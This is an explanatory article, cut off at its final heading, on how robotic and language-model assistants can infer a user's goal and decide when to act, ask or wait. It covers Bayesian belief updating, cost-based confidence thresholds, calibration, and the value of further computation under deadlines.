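# When an assistant should act before it knows what the user wants

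## What does it mean to act before a user's goal is known?

An assistant is a machine that acts to further a user's goal without being told the whole goal. It may be a joystick-controlled robot arm, a household robot, or a language-model agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It has to estimate the goal from the user's words, actions and situation, which researchers call goal inference. The estimate is usually poor at first and improves with time. Acting early may therefore serve the wrong goal, but by the time the estimate is good, the user may have already done the work.

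Several fields address parts of this problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) traces metareasoning, the study of which computations to do and when to stop and act, to an economic theory of the value of information. Roboticists face the problem in shared autonomy, where a person and a machine control a robot together. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers treat goal inference as inverse planning, or reasoning back from actions to goals. They treat the assistant's whole task as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant both pursue a goal that only the person knows.

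A small example makes the choice concrete. A user walks into the kitchen wanting either tea or coffee and has not said which. The household robot can fetch the tea things, fetch the coffee things, or heat water, which both drinks need. It can also hold off, and then it has three ways to use the time: compute more about what it has already observed, watch what the user does next, or ask. It takes one action per time slot, with these payoffs:

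| Robot's action | User wants tea | User wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea things | +10 | −10 |
| Fetch the coffee things | −10 | +10 |
| Heat water | +3 | +3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a robot for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot rates pasta as more likely than rice and fetches it, and the user confirms the guess by tipping the pasta into the pot. If the guess had been wrong, someone would have had to put the pasta back.

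### Inferring the goal from a move

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it currently gives to the possible goals. Bayes' rule revises the belief after each move by the user:

P(goal | move) = P(move | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(move)

Here P(goal) is the belief before the move, and P(move) is the sum of P(move | goal) × P(goal) over all the goals on the list, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. P(move | goal) is the hard term because it needs a model of how people behave. In the usual model, the user tends to choose actions that serve the goal but sometimes does not. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where cost is the effort the user can expect to need to reach the goal after taking that action. The number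 β sets how reliably the user picks actions that lead to the goal with less effort, and at β = 0 the user acts at random.

Say the robot starts with even odds, and the user's first step is towards the left-hand cupboard, where the tea is. A coffee drinker might go there too, for a mug. The model gives the step a probability of 0.6 if the user wants tea and 0.4 if the user wants coffee, so it is 1.5 times as likely under tea. Then

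P(tea | step) = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

and the belief is now 0.6 tea, 0.4 coffee. At that belief, fetching the tea things is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average, which is less than the +3 for heating water, so the belief has not reached the action threshold for fetching.

How much a step changes the robot's belief depends on the β the robot assumes. If left and right are the only steps open to the user, doubling β raises the factor from 1.5 to 2.25 and the belief to 0.69, even though the user took the same step. Taking down a mug doesn't change the belief, because it is equally likely whether the user wants tea or coffee. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) makes the general point that a user's action is informative only where different goals call for different actions.

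Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues model the user as planning for both the user and the robot. Although that plan includes the robot's actions, they use only the user's actions and words as evidence about it. Otherwise, a robot that had stood still so far would take its own stillness as evidence and conclude that the user must want something that needs no help.

### Missing evidence and missing computation

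An assistant can be unsure what a user wants because the user has not yet revealed enough, or because it has not finished working out what the evidence implies. More thinking resolves only the second kind of uncertainty. Sezener calls the two kinds empirical and computational uncertainty. In Sezener's example, a tennis robot preparing a shot can take more readings of the ball's speed and position, or it can use processor time to run its physics model forward on the readings it has. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for one family of statistical models, total uncertainty separates exactly into a part due to finite data and a part due to finite computation.

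In the kitchen, the robot must plan how a coffee drinker would cross the room before it can calculate how likely a coffee drinker is to step left. Its belief stays at 0.5 until it has done this planning for both drinks, even though the user has already stepped left. The belief then rises to 0.6 and stays there, however long the processor runs, until the user moves again or answers a question. At 0.6, the computation is complete but the belief has not converged, if convergence means that the belief has settled on one goal and that neither more evidence nor more computation would change it much.

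*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a model that guesses which target a person is steering a cursor towards. It reports that, on 194 cursor paths not used to fit the model, the guess was right 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. The likelihood is a fairly simple formula about direction and distance, so the early guesses were presumably limited by how little of the path was available, not by processor time. Waiting from the quarter mark to the halfway mark raises accuracy by about 17 percentage points, but the assistant can no longer help with that quarter of the path.

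*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example of a goal that is unknown for lack of computation. One of its tests simulated an attack on computer servers with 20 possible goals. A standard method, which works out a policy for every goal in advance, took about five hours to start. It then gave the true goal a probability of 0.05 after a quarter, half and three quarters of the attack. It would have given the same probability with no observations, because its calculations had not converged. The paper's own method, which extends its hypothetical plans only as new observations arrive, took about six minutes to start and gave the true goal a probability of 0.56 after a quarter of the attack and 0.87 after half. Part of that gap comes from a different model of the user. But the paper also reports a run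 of the standard method with its computation steered to the states the attacker would in fact visit. With its user model and observations unchanged, the standard method then reached 0.53 by the three-quarter mark, which shows that the observations already contained evidence it had lacked the computation to use.

### Beliefs that never settle, or settle on the wrong goal

All of this assumes a user who has one goal, keeps it, and wants something on the assistant's list.

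*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how creative tools handle users' intent, points out that users may not yet know what they want, and that existing tools tend to settle on a single interpretation anyway. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a poem about an animal. A draft about a dog makes them realise that they want the poem to be about a pet. Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help, because they have not formed an answer. A robot that waits until such a user's goal is clear is waiting for the user to decide, and an early attempt, even a wrong one, may help them do so.

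Other users change their minds, and a robot using the simple form of Bayes' rule is slow to detect this. Suppose the robot assigns tea a probability of 0.99 when the user switches to coffee, and every later move favours coffee by the same factor of 1.5. It takes twelve such moves before coffee becomes the more likely goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps a robot arm's belief in any one goal at 0.95 to prevent overconfidence, which in the kitchen example would reduce the twelve moves to eight. A more direct approach is to detect the switch itself. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that interprets certain actions as a change of goal and revises its belief. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) adds a trained detector that, on test data, caught 96.9% of changes in where an operator was driving a robot and 99.11% of changes in what the operator was reaching for,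 each within half a second. These figures don't measure false alarms, which also matter because a robot that wrongly decides the user has switched discards good evidence.

The user may also want something that isn't on the list, such as cocoa. Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so a step with probability 0.06 under tea and 0.04 under coffee gives tea the same probability of 0.6 as before, even though the step was very unlikely under both. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that keeping track of uncertainty does not help here, because the robot still compares its hypotheses without checking whether any of them is right. Their robot estimates β along with the goal. If the user's behaviour looks close to random under every listed goal, the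 estimated β is low, and the robot treats this as a sign that its list is missing something. They concede that the check can fail, especially when the list is long and flexible, because some goal will usually explain an odd movement fairly well and the robot will treat the rest as noise.

Besides having the wrong list of goals, an assistant can be wrong about which options the user had to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that make this mistake and finds that, in the most extreme case, the robot's beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of what the user wants.

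In Fu and colleagues' system, the list of goals changes as the scene develops because a language model keeps proposing new ones. If the user's joystick movements don't match any goal on the list, the robot stops helping and leaves the user in full control. In a study with 12 participants, people completed tasks about as often and as fast as they did steering the arm unaided, but spent less of that time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. The study was small, but users' complaints about a rival system that commits to a single guess are still informative. They said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

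An assistant's belief about the goal can also fail to settle through no fault of the user's. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested helpers in a grid world where a simulated person brings two coloured blocks together. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, large models that newer ones have since overtaken, ran without extended reasoning because the helper had to respond in real time. They didn't speed the person up, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block before the task ended. The helper acted at every step but contributed nothing. Much smaller models, trained for the study to keep several weighted hypotheses, sped the person up by 23% to 24.5%. The same large models did help in a household simulation, by 9.4% and 17.7%, so the grid-world result doesn't show that they are ineffective helpers in general.

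### What waiting costs

Whether the robot should hold off depends on how delay affects the value of its action. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives exact definitions of several forms this can take. With a fixed deadline, an action is worth the same at any moment up to the deadline and has no effect afterward. If the user will leave the kitchen after five slots, the robot loses nothing by using the first four to watch and compute. With a fixed time cost, each slot of delay reduces the value of the result by the same amount c, as when a taxi waits outside with its meter running. Fetching the right things after t slots is then worth 10 − ct, so waiting is worthwhile only if the benefit of watching and computing makes up for the loss. The paper notes that a constant rate of loss can only be an approximation over short periods, since losses do not keep growing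 forever.

Often there is a deadline, but nobody knows when it will come. The user may go to the cupboard at any moment. If the robot gets some warning, such as the user turning round, and can act at once on its best guess so far, it still meets the deadline. Without a warning, it doesn't know when it must act, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff".

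Delay can also reduce an answer's value proportionally. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes a program in an intensive-care unit that refines its estimate of a patient's condition while the patient struggles to breathe. Horvitz multiplies the estimate's value by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. A late action can also cause losses beyond the missed opportunity. *Late but Valuable* (2026) considers language models that run laboratory experiments, where a reaction or cell culture keeps changing while the model works, and a late answer can waste the sample, the reagents and the instrument time.

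A compute budget limits how much computation an assistant can do, regardless of how long it takes. A robot's battery may allow it to simulate only so many routes across the kitchen, and a language model may be limited to a certain number of tokens, the word fragments it produces one after another. For a model that only writes, time rises with the number of tokens. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that token count is no longer a reliable guide to time once an agent calls tools such as a search engine. The total time then includes the wait for each tool, so an agent well within its token limit can still be late. Many tests of language-model agents don't show the effects of delay. According to *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), most use a world that stays the same throughout or pauses while the model reasons. That project's simulated world instead keeps changing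 as the model produces tokens, so a long chain of reasoning can make the model act too late.

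## How confident must an assistant be before it acts?

Suppose the robot has no time left to think or watch and must choose on the belief it already has. Let p be the probability it gives to tea. Fetching the right things gains B, fetching the wrong things loses C, and the best other option is worth h whichever drink the user wants. On average, fetching the tea things is then worth pB − (1 − p)C, which exceeds h when

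p > (C + h) ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. B and C are both 10 in the kitchen, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 if the only alternative is doing nothing, and 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 if the robot can heat water for a sure +3. The robot's belief was 0.6 after the user stepped left, so it should fetch the tea things only if it can't heat water, perhaps because someone else is using the kettle. Doubling β raised that belief to 0.69, which would make fetching the better choice even with the kettle free. The decision can therefore depend on how reliably the robot assumes the user picks efficient actions.

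### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It made this estimate with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

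Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants the service. Doing nothing can then be worse when the user wants help than when they don't, a difference that a single h leaves out. The threshold is the probability that the user wants the service at which acting and not acting have the same expected value, and it changes with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold rises. It falls on a larger screen, where the window covers less, and when the user is in a hurry and loses more by going without help.

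The program can also ask the user, which adds a second threshold. Suppose the right outcome (opening the calendar for someone who wants it, or leaving alone someone who doesn't) is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Suppose also that asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it takes a moment of the user's time. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, acting is worth p on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If questions annoy the user enough to make asking worth less than 0.5, asking is never the best choice and a single threshold of 0.5 remains.

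LookOut's users could set the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. The program also had to time its offers. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer to make its offers on longer messages.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a larger Microsoft Research project on automatic help that preceded LookOut. The team began with studies in which Excel experts in another room watched a participant's screen and typed advice. The participant thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts did not know what tasks the participants had. They could work out people's goals, but were usually quite unsure of them.

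When the experts guessed wrong, participants took the bad advice seriously and tried out the features it mentioned, which the experts then read as a sign that they had guessed right. The loss C therefore includes less reliable evidence about what the user wants, as well as a moment's distraction, because the user's next actions are partly a response to the wrong help. With practice, the experts gave advice less often and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

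The Excel prototype used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, to cover about 40 problems a user might have. Its evidence included searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, and pausing after a burst of activity. A pause makes it more likely that the user wants help, but people also pause when distracted, so the network allowed for both causes. An action's influence faded over time at a rate that experts set.

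The prototype estimated separately what help the user needed and whether the user would welcome it now. When the probability that the user would welcome help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions. The user set that threshold with a slider in the window, which ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer the same help again until the likely topics had changed.

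The Office Assistant, the animated character that Microsoft shipped in Office 97, left most of this out. It covered thousands of goals in each program, but it kept no lasting profile of the user's skill and considered only a few recent actions. Horvitz and colleagues report that its Bayesian results appeared only when the user asked for help. A simpler set of rules determined when the character offered unrequested tips. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. The Assistant's interruptions are poor evidence about probability thresholds because no such threshold controlled them.

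### Why one confidence level does not suit every task

Lumière's slider set one threshold for every kind of help, though the team also experimented with thresholds based on costs and benefits. One threshold is enough only where the stakes are similar. Suppose the kitchen robot fetches when its belief is 0.7 or above and otherwise heats water. If a wrong fetch would break something and cost 30 points, the threshold should be 33 ÷ 40 = 0.825, and fetching at 0.7 loses 2 points on average when heating water would have gained 3. If a wrong fetch costs only 1 point, the threshold should be 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36. At a belief of 0.6, the robot then heats water and gains 3 points when fetching would have gained 5.6 on average.

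The user may also need help and still not want it from the assistant. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a language-model assistant that estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks up when the probability of acceptance is at least

cost of an unwanted offer ÷ (cost of an unwanted offer + probability of need × cost of missed help)

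If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the threshold is 0.5. If the probability of need is only 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.8. PRISM also reasons for longer when its first estimate is close to the threshold, where further reasoning is most likely to change the decision.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

All these formulas assume that the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that guesses it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Suppose the kitchen robot gives tea a probability of 0.7 and fetches the tea things, but users who behave this way want tea only 55% of the time. Fetching is then worth +1 on average, less than the +3 the robot gave up to do it.

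Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it, and all of them overestimated, by 13 to 41 percentage points. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) found average gaps of 24 to 66 points between GPT-5.1's confidence and its success on shopping, household and web tasks.

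The threshold can't depend on this kind of confidence alone, because an agent can be sure how to buy a shirt without knowing which shirt the user wants. Matsnev therefore had agents report their doubt about the request separately, and ask for details when that doubt reached a set level. No single level suited every model, evidently because the same reported number means different things from different models. In household tasks, half of which lacked a detail, raising the level from 0.25 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's score for asking at the right times from 0.71 to 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, but cut GPT-5.1's score from 0.74 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking.

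When a model's probabilities are poor, a threshold computed from the costs can do worse than a flat 0.5. Fu, Tan and colleagues tried several thresholds on a model whose probabilities they had not yet calibrated. With a flat 0.5, the model caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, and 28% of its offers were unwanted. With the computed threshold, it caught 39%, and 40% of its offers were unwanted. A stricter threshold should have kept the offers most likely to be wanted, so the higher unwanted share suggests that the probabilities did not even rank the moments well. In the full, trained system, calibration reduced the unwanted share from 25% to 23%.

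A language model may also fail to apply a threshold to its own confidence. Most of the evidence comes from answering questions, where the decision has the same form. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer scored zero. Under this rule, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.99 when λ is 100. The models kept answering nearly every question as λ rose. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam. But at penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered, because their stated confidence was too high.

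*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports less discouraging results. Gemma 27B, an open model, declined more often when its confidence was low, though it gave that confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have had against the threshold in its instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested smaller models, mostly of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them that they could reply "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that wording, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. An assistant that often holds back may therefore not be weighing the stakes. Moon also recalibrated the models' confidence and applied thresholds to it externally. At a threshold of 0.75, this method, calibrated on one set of trivia questions,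 did worse on a second set than simply telling the models that they could abstain.

### When the goal is not on the list

Better calibration on familiar goals doesn't help a user who wants cocoa, which isn't on the robot's list. Two steps like the first one would still raise the robot's belief that the user wants tea to 0.69, past the 0.65 threshold for fetching.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced this problem with a simulated robot arm. As the arm moved towards a target the robot didn't know, the probability it assigned to one of its known targets quickly rose to 1. A rule that divides control according to that probability would have left the user with no control.

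Their method, confidence-aware shared autonomy (CASA), estimates β separately for each known goal, as a measure of how well that goal explains the user's movements. Leaving out a small constant, the estimate is

β = (time steps × number of joints) ÷ (2 × extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the cost of the best path from the start. CASA picks the most likely goal and gives the user a share of control equal to 1 ÷ β, capped at 1. After ten steps with a seven-joint arm, an extra cost of 7 makes β equal to 5, so the user keeps a fifth of the control. An extra cost of 35 or more makes β 1 or less, which gives the user full control. If β is low for every known goal, the robot can ask the user to demonstrate the missing one.

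In the user study, 11 people steered the simulated arm from a keyboard with CASA, with no assistance, and with an older method that picks a goal and helps more as the arm gets closer to it. When the robot knew the target, CASA did about as well as the older method, and both did better than no assistance. On two unfamiliar tasks, reaching a new target and pouring from a cup, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with CASA than with the older method. With CASA, they did about as well as with no assistance, as they should when the robot hands back control. The older method did produce smoother movements in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

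After five demonstrations of each new task, CASA reduced effort on both compared with no assistance. Participants rated every method poorly on the unfamiliar tasks until CASA had learned them, so they do not seem to have found being left alone helpful. The sample was small and mostly technical, and the researchers acknowledge that CASA could mistake a very clumsy user with a familiar goal for someone doing something new.

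Later systems try to keep their list of possible targets complete. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the robot arm to find targets as they come into view, and reports that methods with a fixed list frustrated users when the list was wrong. An open list can make the system's belief about the user's goal less steady. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the top guess often switches back and forth when models that interpret images and text propose the goals.

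### Silence as an action

CASA's robot steps back when it doesn't recognise the goal. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) assign a value to stepping back. Their agent can stay silent, ask, assist with something the user can refuse, such as a draft, or act. The value of silence includes the opportunities to step in later, because the agent keeps watching. The agent intervenes only if its best permitted intervention is worth more than silence. If another moment of watching is worth 4 to the kitchen robot, then h is 4 and the threshold for fetching rises to 0.7. To calculate that value, the robot has to predict how much its belief about the goal will improve.

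Tang and colleagues treat permission as a separate requirement. The agent may ask for permission, but it may not act without verified permission, however large the expected benefit. They also exclude actions that are too likely to cause severe harm. This limit matters most when nobody can undo the result.

Fixed thresholds provably work when the value of each option changes linearly with the probability that the user needs help, and riskier options gain at least as much as safer ones from each rise in that probability. As the probability rises, the best option then never changes to a less risky one. Horvitz's scheme of doing nothing, asking and acting is one example. A threshold on need alone can fail when something else varies, such as the quality of the help. A good draft may be worth an interruption when a poor one isn't, even if the user is equally likely to need help in both cases.

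*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes a similar rule for programming assistants. The assistant can notify the developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent, and it subtracts the harm of interrupting from the expected benefit. It could estimate that harm from signs such as how fast the developer is typing and whether they have recently dismissed its suggestions.

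An agent can't easily learn from experience whether it was right to stay silent. It sees the refusal when it makes an unwanted offer, but when it stays silent it usually can't tell whether the user wanted help. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent that learns only from accepted offers will favour moments when people accept easily and may overlook other people who would have benefited. They suggest randomising whether the agent intervenes at real decision points, where ethical, and measuring the difference.

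## When is further thinking worth the delay?

When the kitchen robot's belief in tea is 0.6, its best action is to heat water for a sure +3. Suppose it can first wait for another signal about the drink, which is correct 80% of the time, but the delay subtracts 1 from its payoff. By Bayes' rule, its belief in tea rises to 0.857 after a "tea" signal and falls to 0.273 after a "coffee" signal, which leaves 0.727 for coffee. Both 0.857 and 0.727 exceed the 0.65 threshold for fetching, so the robot would fetch whichever drink the signal indicated. It would be right 80% of the time and earn 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. The signal therefore raises the expected payoff from 3 to 6, a net gain of 2 after subtracting 1 for the delay.

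Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), call this quantity the value of computation. Its simplest form looks one computation ahead:

value of computation = expected payoff of the best action afterwards − expected payoff of the best action now − cost of the computation

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it independently in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search. He also distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the cost of reasoning, from type II, which counts it. Horvitz's 1987 paper on the intensive-care program defines the net value of computation as the gain in the value of the action minus the cost of the extra computing. Besides delay, that cost can include a doctor's difficulty in following the program's reasoning.

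The same calculation applies whether the robot gets a signal by watching the user for another moment or by analysing more of a video it has already recorded. Each signal must add new information, though, so running the same program twice on the same frame doesn't help.

### Thinking that cannot change the action

If no possible result of further thinking would change what the assistant does, the thinking adds delay and no benefit. The assistant can therefore be right to act while its belief about what the user wants is still changing.

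*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a program that must decide whether to recommend a ventilator for a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing. An unnecessary ventilator can mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while going without a necessary one can mean cardiac arrest. The program computes an upper and a lower bound on the probability of respiratory failure. On the computer used in the paper, the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the program should recommend a ventilator if the probability is above a threshold of 0.4, and the bounds have reached 0.5 and 0.75. The final probability must be above the threshold, so further computing would only delay treatment. In the paper's sample cases, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the program had computed the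 final probability.

An assistant that simply tries to reduce its uncertainty can therefore waste time. Suppose the kitchen robot can settle one of two details before it serves the drink. The user is equally likely to want the blue mug or the green one, and the wrong mug means a loss of 0.2. There is also a 10% chance that the user wants no milk, and a wrong guess about milk means a loss of 10. The mug is the more uncertain detail, at 1 bit of information against 0.47 for the milk. But settling the mug reduces the expected loss by only 0.1, while settling the milk reduces it by 1. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that the computation that gives the most information about the best choice can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of another that uses the same resources. However, if the possible losses are bounded, a single computation that gives very little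 information cannot have much value.

Whether an option is worth thinking about also depends on the other options, including those whose value is already certain. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain options. Option A is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal chances, option B is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal chances, and checking either subtracts 0.2 from the final value. If these are the only options, B is the default because it is worth 1 on average. Before that subtraction, checking A gains 0.25 on average, since A might turn out to be worth 1.5. Checking B gains nothing, because even at 0.25 B beats A's average of zero. If there is also a third option with a sure value of 1, checking B gains 0.375 on average, because the decision maker can take the sure option if B is worth only 0.25. Checking A still gains 0.25, so B becomes the better one to check. Similarly, whether the kettle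 is free can change what the kitchen robot should think about.

### Looking one step ahead

After the first signal, the robot can do the same calculation again:

| First signal | Best action now | Expected payoff now | With one more signal, before its cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea" | Fetch the tea things | 7.14 | 7.43 | 0.29 |
| "Coffee" | Fetch the coffee things | 4.55 | 6.36 | 1.82 |

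Both gains come from the chance that the second signal contradicts the first, which would return the belief to 0.6 and lead the robot to heat water. After a "tea" signal, the chance of a contradiction is 29%, and heating water would then be only 1 point better than fetching the tea things. After a "coffee" signal, the chance is 36%, and heating water would then be 5 points better than fetching the coffee things. When each signal takes 1 point off the score, the one-step rule is to act after "tea" and continue after "coffee".

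The rule can go wrong because some computations are useful only in combination. Suppose someone else is using the kettle and the belief in tea is 0.857. One more signal would move the belief to 0.96 or back to 0.6. The robot would fetch the tea things in both cases, so the signal has zero value on its own. But there is a 0.126 probability that two signals would both point to coffee, lowering the belief in tea to 0.273. Fetching the coffee things would then be worth 4.55 and fetching the tea things −4.55, a difference of 9.09. Two signals are therefore worth 0.126 × 9.09 = 1.14. If getting each signal subtracts 0.5, the pair has a net value of 0.14, but a robot that looks only one step ahead would never get the first.

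Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best possible plan would stop, though it may stop when that plan would continue. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is hit is far worse than evacuating one unnecessarily. One simulation may not be reassuring enough to call off an evacuation, even though two or more could be.

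### Planning the whole sequence

To avoid stopping too early, an assistant can plan the whole sequence of computations. Hay and colleagues set this up as a metalevel decision process. Its state is the list of results so far. In each state, the assistant can run another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or stop and take the action that looks best. A plan is then worth

expected payoff of the action finally taken − c × expected number of computations

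In the kitchen, each "tea" signal multiplies the odds of tea by 4 and each "coffee" signal divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Suppose each signal reduces the payoff by 1 and there is no deadline. Starting from a belief of 0.6 in tea, the robot does best to wait until one drink is two signals ahead, when its belief is 0.96 in tea or 0.914 in coffee. It then fetches the right drink 94% of the time. Its average payoff is 8.82 before subtracting for signals, and it uses 2.94 signals on average, so its average net payoff is 8.82 − 2.94 = 5.88.

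This changes what the robot should do after a first "tea" signal. In the one-step calculation, a contradictory signal would lead the robot to heat water for 3 points. In fact the robot could go on collecting signals, which makes a belief of 0.6 worth 5.88. Taking another signal at a belief of 0.857 is then worth 7.25 on average, slightly more than the 7.14 for fetching at once. The best plan never heats water, so it is the same when the kettle is in use. With the kettle free, applying the one-step rule afresh after every signal earns 5.81 from the start, only 0.07 less than the best plan. The loss can be much greater in problems where thinking takes little time and a single step seldom changes the action.

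The kitchen plan is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. A US Navy captain had complained that ammunition tests kept using up rounds after the answer was obvious. Wald's test checks the evidence after every observation and stops when the odds pass a limit in either direction. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies the case where the cost of an observation varies and the decision maker learns it only after the observation arrives. The trade-off between cost and error is then the same as if every observation cost its average amount, and being able to abandon slow observations doesn't improve it.

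Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best plan, the average number of computations is at most the gain from knowing the answer for certain divided by the payoff lost to each computation. For the kitchen robot at 0.6, certainty would raise the payoff from 3 to 10 and each signal takes away 1 point, so the average is at most 7 signals. A single run can take longer. Two signals disagree 32% of the time, which returns the robot to 0.6, and about once in 300 runs it is still undecided after ten signals. By then it has lost 10 points, as much as the right drink can earn, but it should still continue, because those points are gone whatever it does and its choice at 0.6 is the same as before.

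### Why the required confidence falls as a deadline nears

Suppose the robot can get only a certain number of further signals before the user leaves the kitchen. With four or more left, it should still wait for another signal at a belief of 0.857. With three or fewer, it should fetch the tea things, because it would have too few chances to recover if the next signal contradicted its belief. With none left, it should fetch either drink if its belief that the user wants that drink is above 0.65.

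If nobody knows when the user will leave, waiting for another signal also risks the user leaving before the robot acts. At 0.857 confidence, the robot would then lose an expected 7.14 points. Another signal is worth only 0.11 points more than fetching immediately, so even a 2% chance that the user leaves during that signal makes fetching the better choice.

Frazier and Yu (2007) prove in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that a decision maker choosing between two hypotheses should keep gathering evidence while its belief lies between an upper and a lower threshold. Without a deadline, these thresholds stay fixed, as in Wald's test. With an uncertain deadline, they move towards each other and eventually meet, at which point the decision maker should choose the more likely hypothesis, however confident it is. The proof covers deadlines that become more likely to arrive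 in the next moment as time passes without them. If the risk is the same at every moment, the decision maker faces the same problem each time, so the thresholds do not move.

In the simulations, each observation was weak evidence, with a probability of 0.55 under one hypothesis and 0.45 under the other. When the deadline was fixed, the confidence required to respond fell gradually, starting well before the last opportunity to respond. An assistant that requires the same confidence until time runs out, and then guesses, would therefore often wait too long.

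The result assumes that missing the deadline loses at least half as much reward as choosing wrongly, which makes even a coin-flip guess no worse than being late. This only just holds in the kitchen without water, where a late robot gets 0 instead of +10 and a wrong one gets −10 instead of +10. If a wrong fetch would break something and score −30, being late would lose only a quarter as much as being wrong, and a robot with a belief of 0.6 should let the deadline pass. Frazier and Yu note that the thresholds can move apart in such cases, so an approaching deadline is a reason to require less confidence only when doing nothing would lose enough reward.

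### Deciding how long to think also takes time

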